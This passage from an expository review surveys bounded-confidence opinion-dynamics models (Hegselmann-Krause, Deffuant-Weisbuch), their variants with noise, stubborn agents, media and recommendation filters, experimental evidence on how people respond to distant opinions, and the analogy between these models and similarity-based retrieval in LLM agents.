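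Su and colleagues proved that such a merger is certain if no shift exceeds ε/2. After finitely many rounds, all opinions lie within ε of one another and stay there, a state they call quasi-consensus because the noise prevents exact agreement. The limit is ε/2 because agents who are all within ε of one another compute the same average, and two shifts of at most ε/2 in opposite directions then leave them at most ε apart. If larger shifts can occur in both directions, they will eventually push some agents more than ε apart. The proof of this second result covers bounds up to 1/3.

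The proof of merger relies on the small chance, in any round, that noise pushes all the lower agents up and all the upper agents down. With unlimited time, a long enough run of such rounds must occur. For the 20 agents in the simulation, counting only shifts of at least 0.01, the proof guarantees a chance of about one in 10⁴⁹⁴ of such a run in every 41 rounds. The simulated agents merged far sooner because clusters can also drift together at random. The random shifts of a cluster's members do not quite cancel out, so its average opinion takes a small random step each round. Two clusters can merge if these steps bring them within ε of each other.

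After a group merges, its shared opinion keeps drifting. Su and colleagues proved that its members will visit both ends of the opinion scale infinitely often. With the noise in their simulation, the opinion of a group of 20 would typically drift by about 0.5 in 37,000 rounds. This kind of noise removes the clusters, but it also means that the shared opinion eventually no longer depends on the agents' initial opinions.

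### Soft bounds and replaced opinions

Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, tested a different exception, in which agents occasionally take account of someone far away. In each round, agent i includes agent j in its average with probability

$$P(i,j)=\begin{cases}\max\{\beta,\ (1-D/\varepsilon)^{1/f}\} & \text{if } D\le\varepsilon\\ \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

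where D is the difference between their opinions. The number f controls how quickly acceptance falls with distance, and β is the smallest chance that any agent has of being heard. With β at zero and f infinite, this is the ordinary HK rule. If ε is 1 and f is 1, an agent 0.3 away has a 70 per cent chance of being heard. If f is 0.05, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

In simulations with 1,000 agents, raising β from zero to 0.001 was enough to produce consensus even at very narrow bounds. Such a small β has an effect because each agent considers 999 others in every round. With two clusters of 500, an agent hears someone from the other cluster every second round on average. Each such contact moves the agent by about 1/500 of the gap between the clusters. Since this happens on both sides, the gap shrinks by about 0.2 per cent per round and halves in about 350 rounds.

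A soft bound alone has the same effect, but more slowly. With ε at 1, f at 0.05 and β at zero, all 20 test populations reached consensus, taking about 30,000 rounds on average to bring all opinions within 10⁻¹⁰ of each other. Anyone who stopped such a simulation after 5,000 rounds could mistake a slow merger for permanent disagreement.

Clusters returned when Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues added a second kind of randomness. After each update, every agent had a probability m of receiving a new opinion, drawn evenly from the whole range. When m was 0.1, clusters formed and persisted even though β was still 0.001. Each cluster lost members to random replacement and gained others as agents with new opinions joined the nearest group. When m was 0.5, replacement was too frequent for social influence to hold any clusters together. The results were similar under the DW rule.

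These clusters are in one respect more durable than those of the basic models, because they form again after they disappear. When all 1,000 agents started at exactly 0.5, replacement broke up the consensus and produced nearly the same clusters as a random start. But with m at 0.1, an agent receives a new opinion every ten rounds on average, so the population can remain divided for a long time while individual agents keep moving between clusters.

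Whether noise merges clusters or preserves them therefore depends on the size of the jumps. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues consider replacement a plausible model of staff turnover, where a newcomer's views are unrelated to those of the person who left. A platform that keeps deleting AI agents and starting new ones also has turnover, but the simulations do not cover newcomers whose opinions are close together.

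### Mixed tolerances

In the simulations so far, all agents share one confidence bound. *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence* (Lorenz, 2008) gave half the population a low bound and half a higher one. In a DW run with 1,000 agents, the bounds were 0.11 and 0.22, both below the usual consensus threshold of about 0.27. A population with only the lower bound formed four large clusters, and one with only the higher bound formed two. The mixed population reached consensus, apart from a few agents at the extremes. An HK run with 150 agents at 0.11 and 150 at 0.19 also ended in agreement, although neither bound alone produced it.

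Closed-minded agents near the middle are too far from the large groups forming on either side to be influenced by them, so they remain as a small central cluster. Open-minded agents in the same place would join one of the side groups and leave the centre empty. Once the central cluster exists, it influences the open-minded agents at the sides, who move toward it. Their closed-minded neighbours are too far from the centre to be influenced by it directly, but they follow the open-minded agents next to them.

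A small HK example shows this second stage. Ten closed-minded agents sit at 0.5. At both 0.3 and 0.7 there are ten closed-minded and ten open-minded agents, with bounds of 0.11 and 0.22. The right side mirrors the left throughout:

| Round | Closed-minded, left | Open-minded, left | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.367 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.389 | 0.500 |
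| 3 | 0.361 | 0.407 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.384 | 0.465 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If all 50 agents had the lower bound, none would move. If all had the higher bound, they would agree from this start too. However, an open-minded population that starts with evenly spread opinions does not usually leave a central cluster to gather around.

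Lorenz found consensus for many other pairs of low bounds, though some DW calculations had not settled after 45,000 steps. He also found that the agreement need not be moderate. When he repeated the DW run with the same agents but a different sequence of random meetings, two large clusters formed and both drifted toward 0. Each had a small group of closed-minded agents just below it. This group ignored the agents in the cluster, but the open-minded members of each cluster moved toward the group below and brought their closed-minded neighbours along.

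Five open-minded agents among 50 can cause such a drift. In one HK run with bounds of 0.1 and 0.3, they drew the whole population to an extreme opinion, at the opposite end from where they had started. With the same starting opinions but a different choice of the five, the population froze into two closed-minded clusters with the open-minded agents stuck between them. The average tolerance was the same in both runs, so it could not be used to predict the outcome.

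### How a fixed agent moves a cluster

The small groups in Lorenz's drifting populations act much like agents that never change their opinion at all. Under the HK rule, suppose n agents share the opinion x and one fixed agent within their bound holds the opinion s. The n agents average themselves with the fixed agent in every round, so

$$x(t+1)-s=\frac{n}{n+1}\,[x(t)-s]$$

The distance between the cluster and the fixed agent shrinks by the same proportion each round. A cluster of 50 covers half the distance in 35 rounds and eventually comes arbitrarily close to the fixed agent. The size of the cluster affects only how long this takes. An ordinary newcomer would be pulled into the cluster at once, but the fixed agent stays in place, so only the cluster moves.

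A fixed agent can also cause separate clusters to merge. With a bound of 0.2, two clusters of 50 agents at 0.4 and 0.7 are too far apart to influence each other, but a fixed agent at 0.55 influences both. After 21 rounds, the clusters are close enough to influence each other, and they merge. Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, studied rival stubborn groups in the HK model and likewise found that such groups often made a population more moderate.

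Adding fixed agents does not always attract more followers. Glass and Glass found many cases in which the most successful group was neither the largest nor the smallest, and neither the most extreme nor the most central. An example with two ordinary agents shows how size can be a disadvantage. They start at 0.5 and 0.75 with a bound of 0.3, and a single fixed agent is at 1. At first, only the upper agent is within range of the fixed one. The lower agent also influences the upper one, slowing its move toward 1, and is itself drawn upward. After three rounds the lower agent is at 0.74, close enough for the fixed agent to influence it too, and both then move toward 1.

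With ten fixed agents at 1 instead, the upper agent moves to 0.938 in the first round and the lower one only to 0.625. They are now more than 0.3 apart, so the lower agent stays at 0.625 permanently. The larger group attracts the upper agent so quickly that it can no longer draw in the lower one through it. Glass and Glass also report that a small change in the settings can move all the ordinary agents from one stubborn group to its rival.

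### Extremists and media sources

Fixed or nearly fixed agents have most often represented political extremists. Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002), in *How can extremism prevail?*, gave each agent an uncertainty u as well as an opinion x, so that it covers a range from x − u to x + u. When agent i meets agent j, the overlap h between their ranges determines the influence. If h is greater than $u_i$, agent j changes both its opinion and its uncertainty:

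$$x_j \leftarrow x_j+\mu\left(\frac{h}{u_i}-1\right)(x_i-x_j), \qquad u_j \leftarrow u_j+\mu\left(\frac{h}{u_i}-1\right)(u_i-u_j)$$

Confident agents have more influence under this rule. An extremist at 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.05 covers the range from 0.9 to 1, and a moderate at 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.4 covers 0.2 to 1. Their ranges overlap by 0.1, which is twice the extremist's uncertainty, so with μ at 0.5 the moderate moves to 0.775. Its uncertainty also falls to 0.225, which makes it harder to move back. The extremist does not change, because the overlap is only a quarter of the moderate's uncertainty.

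*How Can Extremism Prevail?* simulated populations that started with a small proportion of such extremists at the two ends of the range. Depending on the settings, the population stayed mostly central, split between the extremes or moved to a single extreme. The move to a single extreme sometimes happened even when both ends had equal numbers of extremists. How often each outcome occurs is less certain, because researchers who later rebuilt the model wrote two programs whose results matched each other but differed considerably from the published ones.

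In the models above, an agent can escape a fixed source by being far enough away. Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, removed this protection. They used the DW model with opinions from −1 to 1 and two media sources fixed at −M and M. In each step, a randomly chosen agent has a 10 per cent chance of hearing one of the sources, however distant, and moves halfway toward it. Otherwise it has an ordinary DW meeting with another agent. The chance that the source it hears is the positive one is

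$$p_+(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5x}}$$

An agent in the middle hears both sources equally often, and an agent at 0.5 hears the positive source about 92 per cent of the time.

The simulations with media never produced more than two large clusters. When M was 0.5, the outcome changed from two clusters to one at a confidence bound of about 0.5, which corresponds to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. When M was above 0.4, a single cluster drifted from the middle toward one of the two media sources, even though they were equally strong and equally extreme.

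To explain the drift, Zheng and Porter treated the cluster as a single unit at position x and calculated its average movement:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{p_M}{4}\left[M\tanh\left(\frac{5x}{2}\right)-x\right]$$

Here $p_M$ is the 10 per cent chance of hearing a source, and tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1 and roughly equals its argument near zero. A cluster slightly to the right of the middle hears the right-hand source more often, which pulls it further right. The left-hand source is now further away, so it moves agents further when they hear it. Near the middle, the first effect is 2.5Mx and the second is x. If M is above 0.4, the first is larger, and even a tiny accidental displacement grows until the two effects balance, at about 0.355 for M = 0.5. The simulated clusters stopped slightly short of the predicted positions, probably because they were not single points.

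The agreement may not last after the cluster stops drifting. In a run with both M and the bound at 0.65, the cluster drifted for about 3 million steps, and a second large cluster appeared on the other side after about 10 million. One likely reason is that an agent in the main cluster occasionally hears the distant source twice in a row. This moves it from about 0.58 to about −0.34, out of reach of its former group. From there it hears the negative source about 85 per cent of the time and is unlikely to return. A source that everyone hears can therefore keep clusters apart by continually moving agents into the smaller one.

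### Partners chosen by similarity

A filter changes who meets whom without changing how agents respond when they meet. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, added one to the DW model to imitate platforms that show users like-minded content. After drawing agent i at random, the model chooses its partner j with probability

$$p_i(j)=\frac{d_{ij}^{-\gamma}}{\sum_{k\ne i} d_{ik}^{-\gamma}}$$

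where $d_{ij}$ is the difference between the two opinions and γ is the strength of the filter. With γ at zero, all partners are equally likely. If there are three candidates at distances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, their chances are 60, 30 and 10 per cent when γ is 1, and about 78, 20 and 2 per cent when γ is 2. The usual confidence bound then decides whether the meeting has any effect.

Sîrbu and colleagues ran each setting 85 times with 500 agents. They measured the effective number of clusters, which accounts for cluster size so that a few stragglers don't count as a full cluster. Two equal halves count as 2, and a split of 400 to 100 counts as about 1.5. At a bound of 0.35, agents agreed when there was no filter, but additional clusters began to appear when γ reached 1.3. At a bound of 0.32, the average was nearly two clusters at a γ of 1.6. At a bound of 0.2, populations already formed two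 clusters without a filter and moved toward three as γ increased.

Even where agents still reached agreement, they took much longer. At a bound of 0.4, the number of meetings needed grew roughly as the exponential of $\gamma^{3.4}$, so a filter with a γ of 1.6 multiplies it by about 140. Many of the extra meetings were between agents who already agreed, but the number of meetings that changed an opinion grew almost as fast.

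The runs with a bound of 1 best show what filters do alone, because any two agents who met would compromise. Several clusters coexisted for a long time, but the population always ended in one. This filter never reduces the chance of a distant meeting to zero, so the effects of rare contacts accumulate over many meetings, as they did with β above. The filter produced permanent clusters only when agents also ignored distant partners they met.

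In tests with 100 to 1,000 agents, the filter split small populations more readily than large ones. It also split populations more readily if they began with a gap in the middle of the opinion range, and the effect of the gap added to that of the filter. A small group of agents already divided into two camps would therefore need less filtering to stay split than the main results suggest.

These simulations all concern a single question. With value profiles, the effect of a given bound or filter depends on the number of questions. For example, two agents might interact only if their answers differ by no more than 0.3 on every question. If answers are random and independent, the chance that two agents qualify is 51 per cent with one question, 13 per cent with three and about 0.1 per cent with ten.

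A filter of the kind Sîrbu and colleagues used instead becomes weaker as the number of questions grows. With one question and γ at 1.6, an agent is about 40 times as likely to choose a partner at a distance of 0.03 as one at 0.3. With 100 independent questions and straight-line distance, the distance between two agents is typically within 6 per cent of the average. An agent is only about 18 per cent more likely to choose a partner 10 per cent closer than average than one at the average distance. Answers to real value questions are often correlated, which lessens both effects, but a bound or filter strength from a one-question simulation still cannot be applied to value profiles without adjustment.

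### Contacts that change with experience

Agents may also filter their own contacts by returning to partners with whom they have agreed. *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities* (Thompsky, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives every pair of connected agents in the DW model a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how likely they are to meet. Each compromise moves the weight a fixed fraction of the way toward 1. A meeting between agents whose opinions are too far apart to compromise multiplies it by a fixed factor below 1. If the fraction and the factor are both 0.5, a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.75 after one compromise or falls to 0.25 after one meeting without compromise.

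Thompsky and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the weights approach 1 between agents who end with the same opinion and 0 between agents who end with different ones. In simulations where every pair of agents could meet, the changing weights had little effect on how fragmented the population became. But in a network of 379 researchers linked by joint papers, a bound of 0.2 and low starting weights produced more fragmentation than the ordinary DW model. When every pair could meet and the bound was small, the changing weights often ended the process sooner, because agents had fewer meetings with others they would ignore. In sparse networks, a steep penalty for refusal slowed the process.

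In most of these simulations, opinions would have divided even if agents had not chosen their partners, and the pattern of contacts followed the division. A map of contacts in which agents talk only to their own side is therefore not enough evidence that the choice of partners caused the division.

In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated agents whose opinions and contacts both change under a recommendation system. Each of the 500 agents follows about 15 others and holds an opinion between −1 and 1. In every round, an agent sees posts from those it follows and ten recommended posts, and its opinion moves part of the way toward the average of the posts within 0.45 of its own opinion. It may then stop following someone outside that bound and instead follow the author of a recommended post within it. The system recommends posts at random, posts from agents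 who share many contacts with the agent, or posts with the opinions closest to the agent's own.

Whether opinions or the network split first depended mainly on how quickly agents changed their opinions compared with how quickly they replaced their contacts. Opinions split first if they changed quickly, but slower change gave agents time to replace their contacts, so the network separated first. When the two speeds were similar, recommending the closest opinions favoured early separation of the network. It also helped populations that eventually agreed to avoid a temporary split.

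Reposting had a clearer effect on the final state. Without it, populations whose networks separated first almost always reached consensus. When agents could repost what they had read, a substantial share of these populations ended up divided. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to small local groups that trap slow-moving agents. Reposts also keep spreading opinions that their original authors may have since abandoned, which could help hold such groups in place. All of these runs used a single confidence bound, so they do not show how much tolerance would overcome the effect.

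The way a system suggests new contacts can also determine the size of the groups. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) uses a simpler model with only two opinions and no compromise. In each step, one of 100 agents either copies a random neighbour's opinion or redirects one of its links to someone who shares its own. When agents could link to any like-minded agent, frequent relinking split the network into two groups of about equal size. When they could choose only among their neighbours' neighbours, the network broke into many small groups and isolated agents. In networks that began with tightly knit neighbourhoods, the most common group size was about eight. Many of these groups held the same opinion, so counting groups would greatly overstate the number of viewpoints.

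### What a simulation can establish

A simulation of this kind can show that a mechanism is sufficient. In the DW runs of Sîrbu and colleagues, only the choice of partners changed, so that choice must have caused the additional clusters. Veider and colleagues defend simple rules for this reason. They argue that language models are poor tools for isolating causes, because training introduces biases that researchers cannot inspect. The drawback is that every agent in their model behaves alike and the content of messages plays no part.

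Showing that a mechanism can produce clusters in a simulation does not show that it is at work in a real population. Clusters also form without any filter, and a filter, a stubborn minority or steady turnover can each leave a population in two camps, so the final opinions alone may not be enough to identify the cause. Sîrbu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet proved a link between online filtering and polarization, and their simulation could not prove one either.

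Simulations also cannot determine how their settings should be chosen. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues point out that researchers know little about how narrow people's confidence bounds are, when they widen, and whether exceptions to them are random. These gaps matter because the predictions are sensitive to these settings. Among 1,000 agents with otherwise strict bounds, a one-in-a-thousand chance of hearing a distant view was enough to merge every cluster. Only experiments can show whether real agents listen to distant views that often.

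## Experiments on whether people ignore distant opinions

Experimenters test the confidence bound by asking a person for an opinion, showing them someone else's, and asking again. They compare how far people move at different distances between the two opinions. If the bound is strict, the shift should grow with distance up to ε and be zero beyond it. Influence might instead fade gradually, or people might move away from views that are too distant, which researchers call repulsion or negative influence.

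Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, cover both alternatives to the strict bound with one formula:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha\,(1-\gamma d)\,(x_j-x_i)$$

Here d is the distance between the two opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the persuasiveness of the message, and γ measures how quickly influence weakens with distance. If γ is zero, people move the same share of the way toward the other opinion at any distance. If γ is between 0 and 1, that share shrinks with distance but stays positive. If γ is above 1, people move away from any opinion more than 1/γ away, though never past the ends of the scale.

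The difference matters a great deal in the long run. Suppose two agents at 0.2 and 0.8 keep meeting, with α at 0.5:

| Response to distance | After one meeting | After two meetings | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bound of 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 | No change |
| Fading influence, γ = 0.5 | 0.41 and 0.59 | 0.492 and 0.508 | Agreement at 0.5 |
| Repulsion, γ = 2 | 0.14 and 0.86 | 0 and 1 | Opposite extremes |

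Groups do not stay apart just because influence fades as opinions grow more distant, as the simulations with soft bounds also showed. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues point out that Abelson's 1964 models already allowed for this fading.

### Factual estimates

Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. Participants rated how sure they were from 1 to 6, saw another participant's answer and rating, and could then revise their own. They kept their answer in 53 per cent of the 885 cases, compromised in 43 per cent and adopted the other answer in 4 per cent. When they compromised, they moved on average 40 per cent of the way to the other answer.

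Moussaïd and colleagues measured the distance between two answers as a share of the participant's own answer. Below 0.3, people usually kept their answer and often became surer of it. Influence was strongest between 0.3 and 1.1 and weaker beyond that, but most people still compromised if the other person was much surer than they were. Influence seems to fade at larger distances, and how far people will listen depends on who is surer, so no single ε describes their behavior.

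The evidence for weakening is more limited than it seems. Distance is measured relative to a person's own answer, so someone who answers 100 and sees 250 is at a distance of 1.5, while someone who answers 250 and sees 100 is at a distance of 0.6. If all answers are positive, a lower answer is always less than 1 away. The results beyond 1.1 therefore come only from people who saw a number more than twice their own, and there were few such cases.

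Chacoma and Zanette (*Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, 2015) ran a similar experiment with 85 students in Argentina and 20 questions, and found that the distance between two people's answers hardly mattered. Whether students kept their answer, compromised or adopted the other person's depended mainly on who was surer. According to the curves they fitted, 68 per cent of students kept their answer when both people were equally sure. When the student was completely unsure and the other person completely sure, only 10 per cent kept their answer and 62 per cent adopted the other person's.

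However, Chacoma and Zanette invented the answers that students saw, and all were within 20 per cent of the truth. Students whose own answers were far from the ones they saw were usually far from the truth as well, so the experiment does not show how people treat distant answers that seem wrong. On factual questions, a large difference can suggest that someone has made a mistake, which is a good reason to discount an outlier. That reason is much weaker for questions of taste or morality.

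### Opinions without a correct answer

Psychologists studied how distance between opinions affects persuasion long before bounded-confidence models existed. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2014) reports that early experiments found opinion change grew in proportion to distance, while later ones found that it peaked at some distance and then declined. Opinion change can decline this way without a cutoff. For example, with γ at 0.8 in the formula above, the shift is largest at a distance of 0.625, but people at opposite ends of the scale still move toward each other.

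Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, looked for such a decline on issues with no correct answer. In their first experiment, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen gave opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, saw one other person's opinion and answered again. Over 617 exchanges, the average shift toward the other person grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the two opinions. The fitted curve gives a shift of about 2 points at a distance of 20, 10 points at 50 and 17 points at 80.

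In the second experiment, Takács and colleagues paired 100 students from all faculties for 850 live exchanges and used the results to check directly for a confidence bound. If people ignore distant views, the share who do not change their answer should rise with distance. Instead, it fell from 75 per cent when the two opinions were closest, where there was little room to move, to 50.5 per cent in the second quarter of distances. It was 50.8 per cent in the more distant half.

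The strict rule is hard to reconcile with these results even if people's bounds differ. If some people had narrow bounds and others wide ones, the share who made no change would still rise as distance exceeded more people's limits. The flat share fits better with people being open or closed to influence on an issue regardless of distance. It also means that about half of these students changed their answers after seeing a distant view. In simulation, much rarer exceptions to the rule were enough to merge clusters.

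Some of this movement may have happened without influence, because a person who happens to give an unusually extreme answer the first time tends to give a more moderate one the second time. This can look like movement toward a distant source, and the experiments cannot separate the two effects because every participant saw someone else's opinion. The students may also have assumed that their anonymous partners were much like themselves, and in the laboratory they had to look at an opinion they might have skipped elsewhere.

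In *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion*, Mäs similarly reports that participants in an online experiment moved toward the average opinion of others in proportion to their distance from it. In a separate experiment, social influence reduced polarization.

Other results give bounded confidence some support. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment by Balietti and others on wealth redistribution, in which people who felt close to a peer were more likely to converge with that peer. This shows that closeness matters, but not that influence stops at a fixed distance. Carpentras, Maher and colleagues (2022), in *Deriving an Opinion Dynamics Model from Experimental Data*, found that people with extreme opinions changed much less than people with neutral ones. Very large distances occur only between people near opposite ends of a scale, so researchers could easily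 mistake these people's stubbornness for a confidence bound.

### Movement away from distant views

Psychologists have reported since the 1950s that a persuasive message can push people in the opposite direction, which they called a boomerang effect. Takács and colleagues argue that many of the experiments on this effect had confounded designs. In some, participants saw the views of an opposing group together with those of more extreme members of their own group, so they may have moved toward their own side rather than away from the other.

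In the second experiment by Takács and colleagues, only 7 per cent of answers moved away from the partner's opinion. The researchers also tried to make some partners unlikeable, for example by telling participants that a partner had betrayed them in a game or sent them an insulting message. With these partners, the share rose only to 9 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. But this was a weak test of dislike, because participants rated these partners 57 out of 100 on average, against 60 for the others.

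Keijzer and colleagues looked for repulsion where it seemed more likely. They recruited 199 politically interested Facebook users in the Netherlands and showed them short arguments about development aid and tax deals with multinationals. Their estimates imply the following average shifts on a 100-point scale:

| Distance from the argument | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the argument | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.1 | −5.0 |

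Influence appears to fade as opinions grow further apart and to turn into repulsion at a distance of about 80. But these estimates are very uncertain, and a model with no distance effect fitted the data equally well. Keijzer and colleagues consider the evidence for repulsion weak.

The wording of the argument had a clearer effect. Keijzer and colleagues wrote some versions in terms of harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, and others in terms of loyalty, authority and purity, which tend to appeal to the right. When the wording suited a reader's politics, the fitted model predicted that the reader would move toward the argument, however far apart their positions were. It predicted that the most right-wing readers would move away from an argument about harm and fairness even if they already agreed with its conclusion. A rule based only on the distance between positions cannot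 reproduce this. The effect was no longer detectable among readers who answered again a week later.

A follow-up with 272 people used arguments from earlier participants, and about a third of respondents saw no argument on one of the topics. Those who read an argument changed their opinions no more than those who did not. Short messages from strangers may have little effect on political opinions, however far apart the views are.

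Field experiments have produced some evidence of repulsion. Starnini and colleagues cite one on Twitter in which conservatives became more conservative after a bot showed them posts expressing opposing political views. They conclude that the effect is far from universal and that nobody can yet reliably predict when it will occur.

Keijzer and colleagues then put their estimates into a simulation of 50 agents who each met only the agents with the most similar opinions. In an earlier version with strong repulsion, letting agents meet more distant partners could push the population to opposite extremes. With the measured responses, wider contact brought opinions closer together, because repulsion was too rare to outweigh attraction.

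On the whole, the experiments suggest that people with distant opinions still influence each other, though perhaps less strongly, and they favour this over a strict bound or general repulsion. Repeated indefinitely, such influence would lead a connected population to agreement, but it might not if some people never move or if new experiences keep changing opinions. People may also pick up mainly arguments for the side they already lean toward. Starnini and colleagues cite an experiment by Mäs and Flache in which this kind of exchange could explain polarization without repulsion. They also describe British discussion groups whose members became more extreme after talking to like-minded people. Plain averaging cannot produce that, because it never moves anyone beyond the most extreme opinion already in the group.

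This evidence is weaker for values than for ordinary opinions. Takács and colleagues chose issues that were moderately important to their participants, and Keijzer and colleagues avoided topics so divisive that nobody would change their mind. People may well treat distant views differently when a conviction is central to their lives.

### Fitting the models to surveys

Even a rule that describes single conversations well may fail to predict how a population changes. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tested the HK and DW models, a model derived from the experiment by Carpentras and colleagues, and a more elaborate psychological model. They used the European Social Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about every two years. After fitting each model to early rounds, they used each later round to predict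 the next, and scored the predictions as

$$V = 1-\frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of predicting no change}}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting no change scores 0.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras first tried the method on artificial data. It found settings that reproduced the changes in opinion when the HK or DW model had generated the data and the changes were large enough. They then chose six survey questions on which opinion had shifted noticeably, including immigration in the United Kingdom, religious belief in Portugal and satisfaction with democracy in Finland. All four models scored around zero on these questions. The fitting procedure had mostly switched off social influence, for example by setting the confidence bound close to zero or allowing almost no meetings.

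A fitted bound near zero means that the model predicted best when its agents did nothing, not that people ignore everyone else. Starnini and colleagues describe research which found that the overall spread of opinion in these surveys is remarkably stable, although individuals often change their minds. Answers to many questions also form five peaks: one in the centre, one at each extreme, and one between the centre and each extreme. The HK and DW models instead pull nearby opinions into ever tighter clusters.

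The survey used in this test interviews different people each round and does not record whom they talk to, and news or economic events can change opinions between rounds. The scoring also penalizes models with a lot of randomness, even when they are correct. The poor results are therefore evidence against using these models for forecasting, but they do not show that the confidence bound is the cause.

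### Why social-media data are weaker evidence

Social media record both contacts and opinions, but their users choose many of their contacts. Suppose people respond to every opinion they see, however distant, but follow only accounts within 0.1 of their own view. A researcher who fits the HK model to their posts could easily conclude that ε is 0.1, because the data contain no responses to anything further away. If the platform then began to show distant posts, users would start to converge even though the fitted model predicted no effect.

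The choice of data can also make camps look separate. Starnini and colleagues describe a study of Twitter before the 2010 US congressional elections, in which the network of reposts was highly segregated but the network of mentions was not. Reposting often signals agreement, so a map of reposts largely shows who agrees with whom. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark object in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation* that studies of echo chambers fail to distinguish friendly from hostile interactions. Two camps that argue constantly are in contact, even if neither persuades the other.

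Researchers can avoid self-selection by changing what users see. In an experiment on Facebook around the 2020 US presidential election, they reduced content from politically like-minded sources. Starnini and colleagues report that polarized attitudes did not decline over the three months of the study. This is hard to reconcile with a simple model in which people move toward whatever opinions they see. But three months may be too short for small shifts to add up, and Meta, which owns Facebook, had special measures against misinformation in place at the time.

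## Similarity search as a rule for who hears whom

Many AI agents read only a small part of the text available to them, and a similarity search often selects that part. The search determines whose writing an agent reads, much as the confidence bound in the HK model determines whose opinions an agent takes into account. Whether the search also divides agents by their values depends on how many texts it returns and whether texts that express similar values score as similar.

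### How retrieved text reaches an agent

Retrieval relies on an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that similar texts get similar lists. The agent's software embeds each text when storing it. When a new task arrives, the software embeds a query, usually the task description or question, and scores every stored text against it. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, give the usual score, cosine similarity:

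$$\mathrm{sim}(Q,D)=\frac{M(Q)\cdot M(D)}{\lVert M(Q)\rVert\,\lVert M(D)\rVert}$$

Here M(Q) and M(D) are the embeddings of the query and of a stored text. The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software adds the highest-scoring texts to the language model's input, and the model writes its next text from that input. If the software stores the new text, later searches can return it.

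Agents often fetch only a few texts. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an agent that answers questions about medical records fetched four earlier cases for each task, an agent that plans a car's path fetched one, and an agent that detects network attacks fetched three.

Software can select matches by a cutoff or by rank. With a cutoff, it fetches every text whose similarity score is above a fixed value, which works like a confidence bound. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two texts is 2(1 − similarity), so a cutoff of 0.7 corresponds to a distance of about 0.77. Selection by rank is a nearest-neighbour rule that fetches the k best matches, whatever their scores. If the best match in a store scores only 0.5, a cutoff of 0.7 returns nothing, while a search for the top five still returns five texts.

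The comparison with opinion models holds only if the agents' queries reflect their own positions or the agents search separate stores. In those models, an agent's own opinion determines whom it hears. A search query often contains only the task, so two agents with opposite views that send the same query to the same store will read the same texts.

Some systems rank texts by more than similarity. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Generative Agents, an early system of simulated characters that scored memories by both relevance and recency. A recent text can then reach an agent even if it is a poor match. In the simulations with soft bounds, even rare contacts of this kind merged clusters.

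### How many groups can form

Rossi and Frasca had online recommendation in mind when they studied the nearest-neighbour rule mathematically. In *Asynchronous opinion dynamics on the k-nearest-neighbors graph* (Rossi and Frasca, 2018), one random agent at a time replaces its opinion with the average of the k opinions closest to its own. The agent may count itself among the k. Ceragioli, Frasca and Rossi (2020), in *Modeling limited attention in opinion dynamics by topological interactions*, exclude the agent itself and let all opinions move continuously:

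$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_{j\in N_i}(x_j-x_i)$$

The set $N_i$ contains the k other agents whose opinions are closest to agent i's.

The smallest possible group follows from counting. Call a group closed if no member hears anyone outside it. Every agent always hears k others, so a member of a closed group needs k fellow members, and the group has at least k + 1 members in all. A population of n agents therefore has room for at most n/(k + 1) closed groups, rounded down. If agents count themselves, k members are enough. For 30 agents the limits are:

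| Agents heard (k) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 15 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most closed groups, agents not counting themselves | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Most closed groups, agents counting themselves | 30 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If agents do not count themselves among their k nearest neighbours, 30 agents can form at most five closed groups when k is 5. When k is 15, they can form only one, because two groups would need at least 32 agents. These limits do not depend on the number of value questions or the distance measure.

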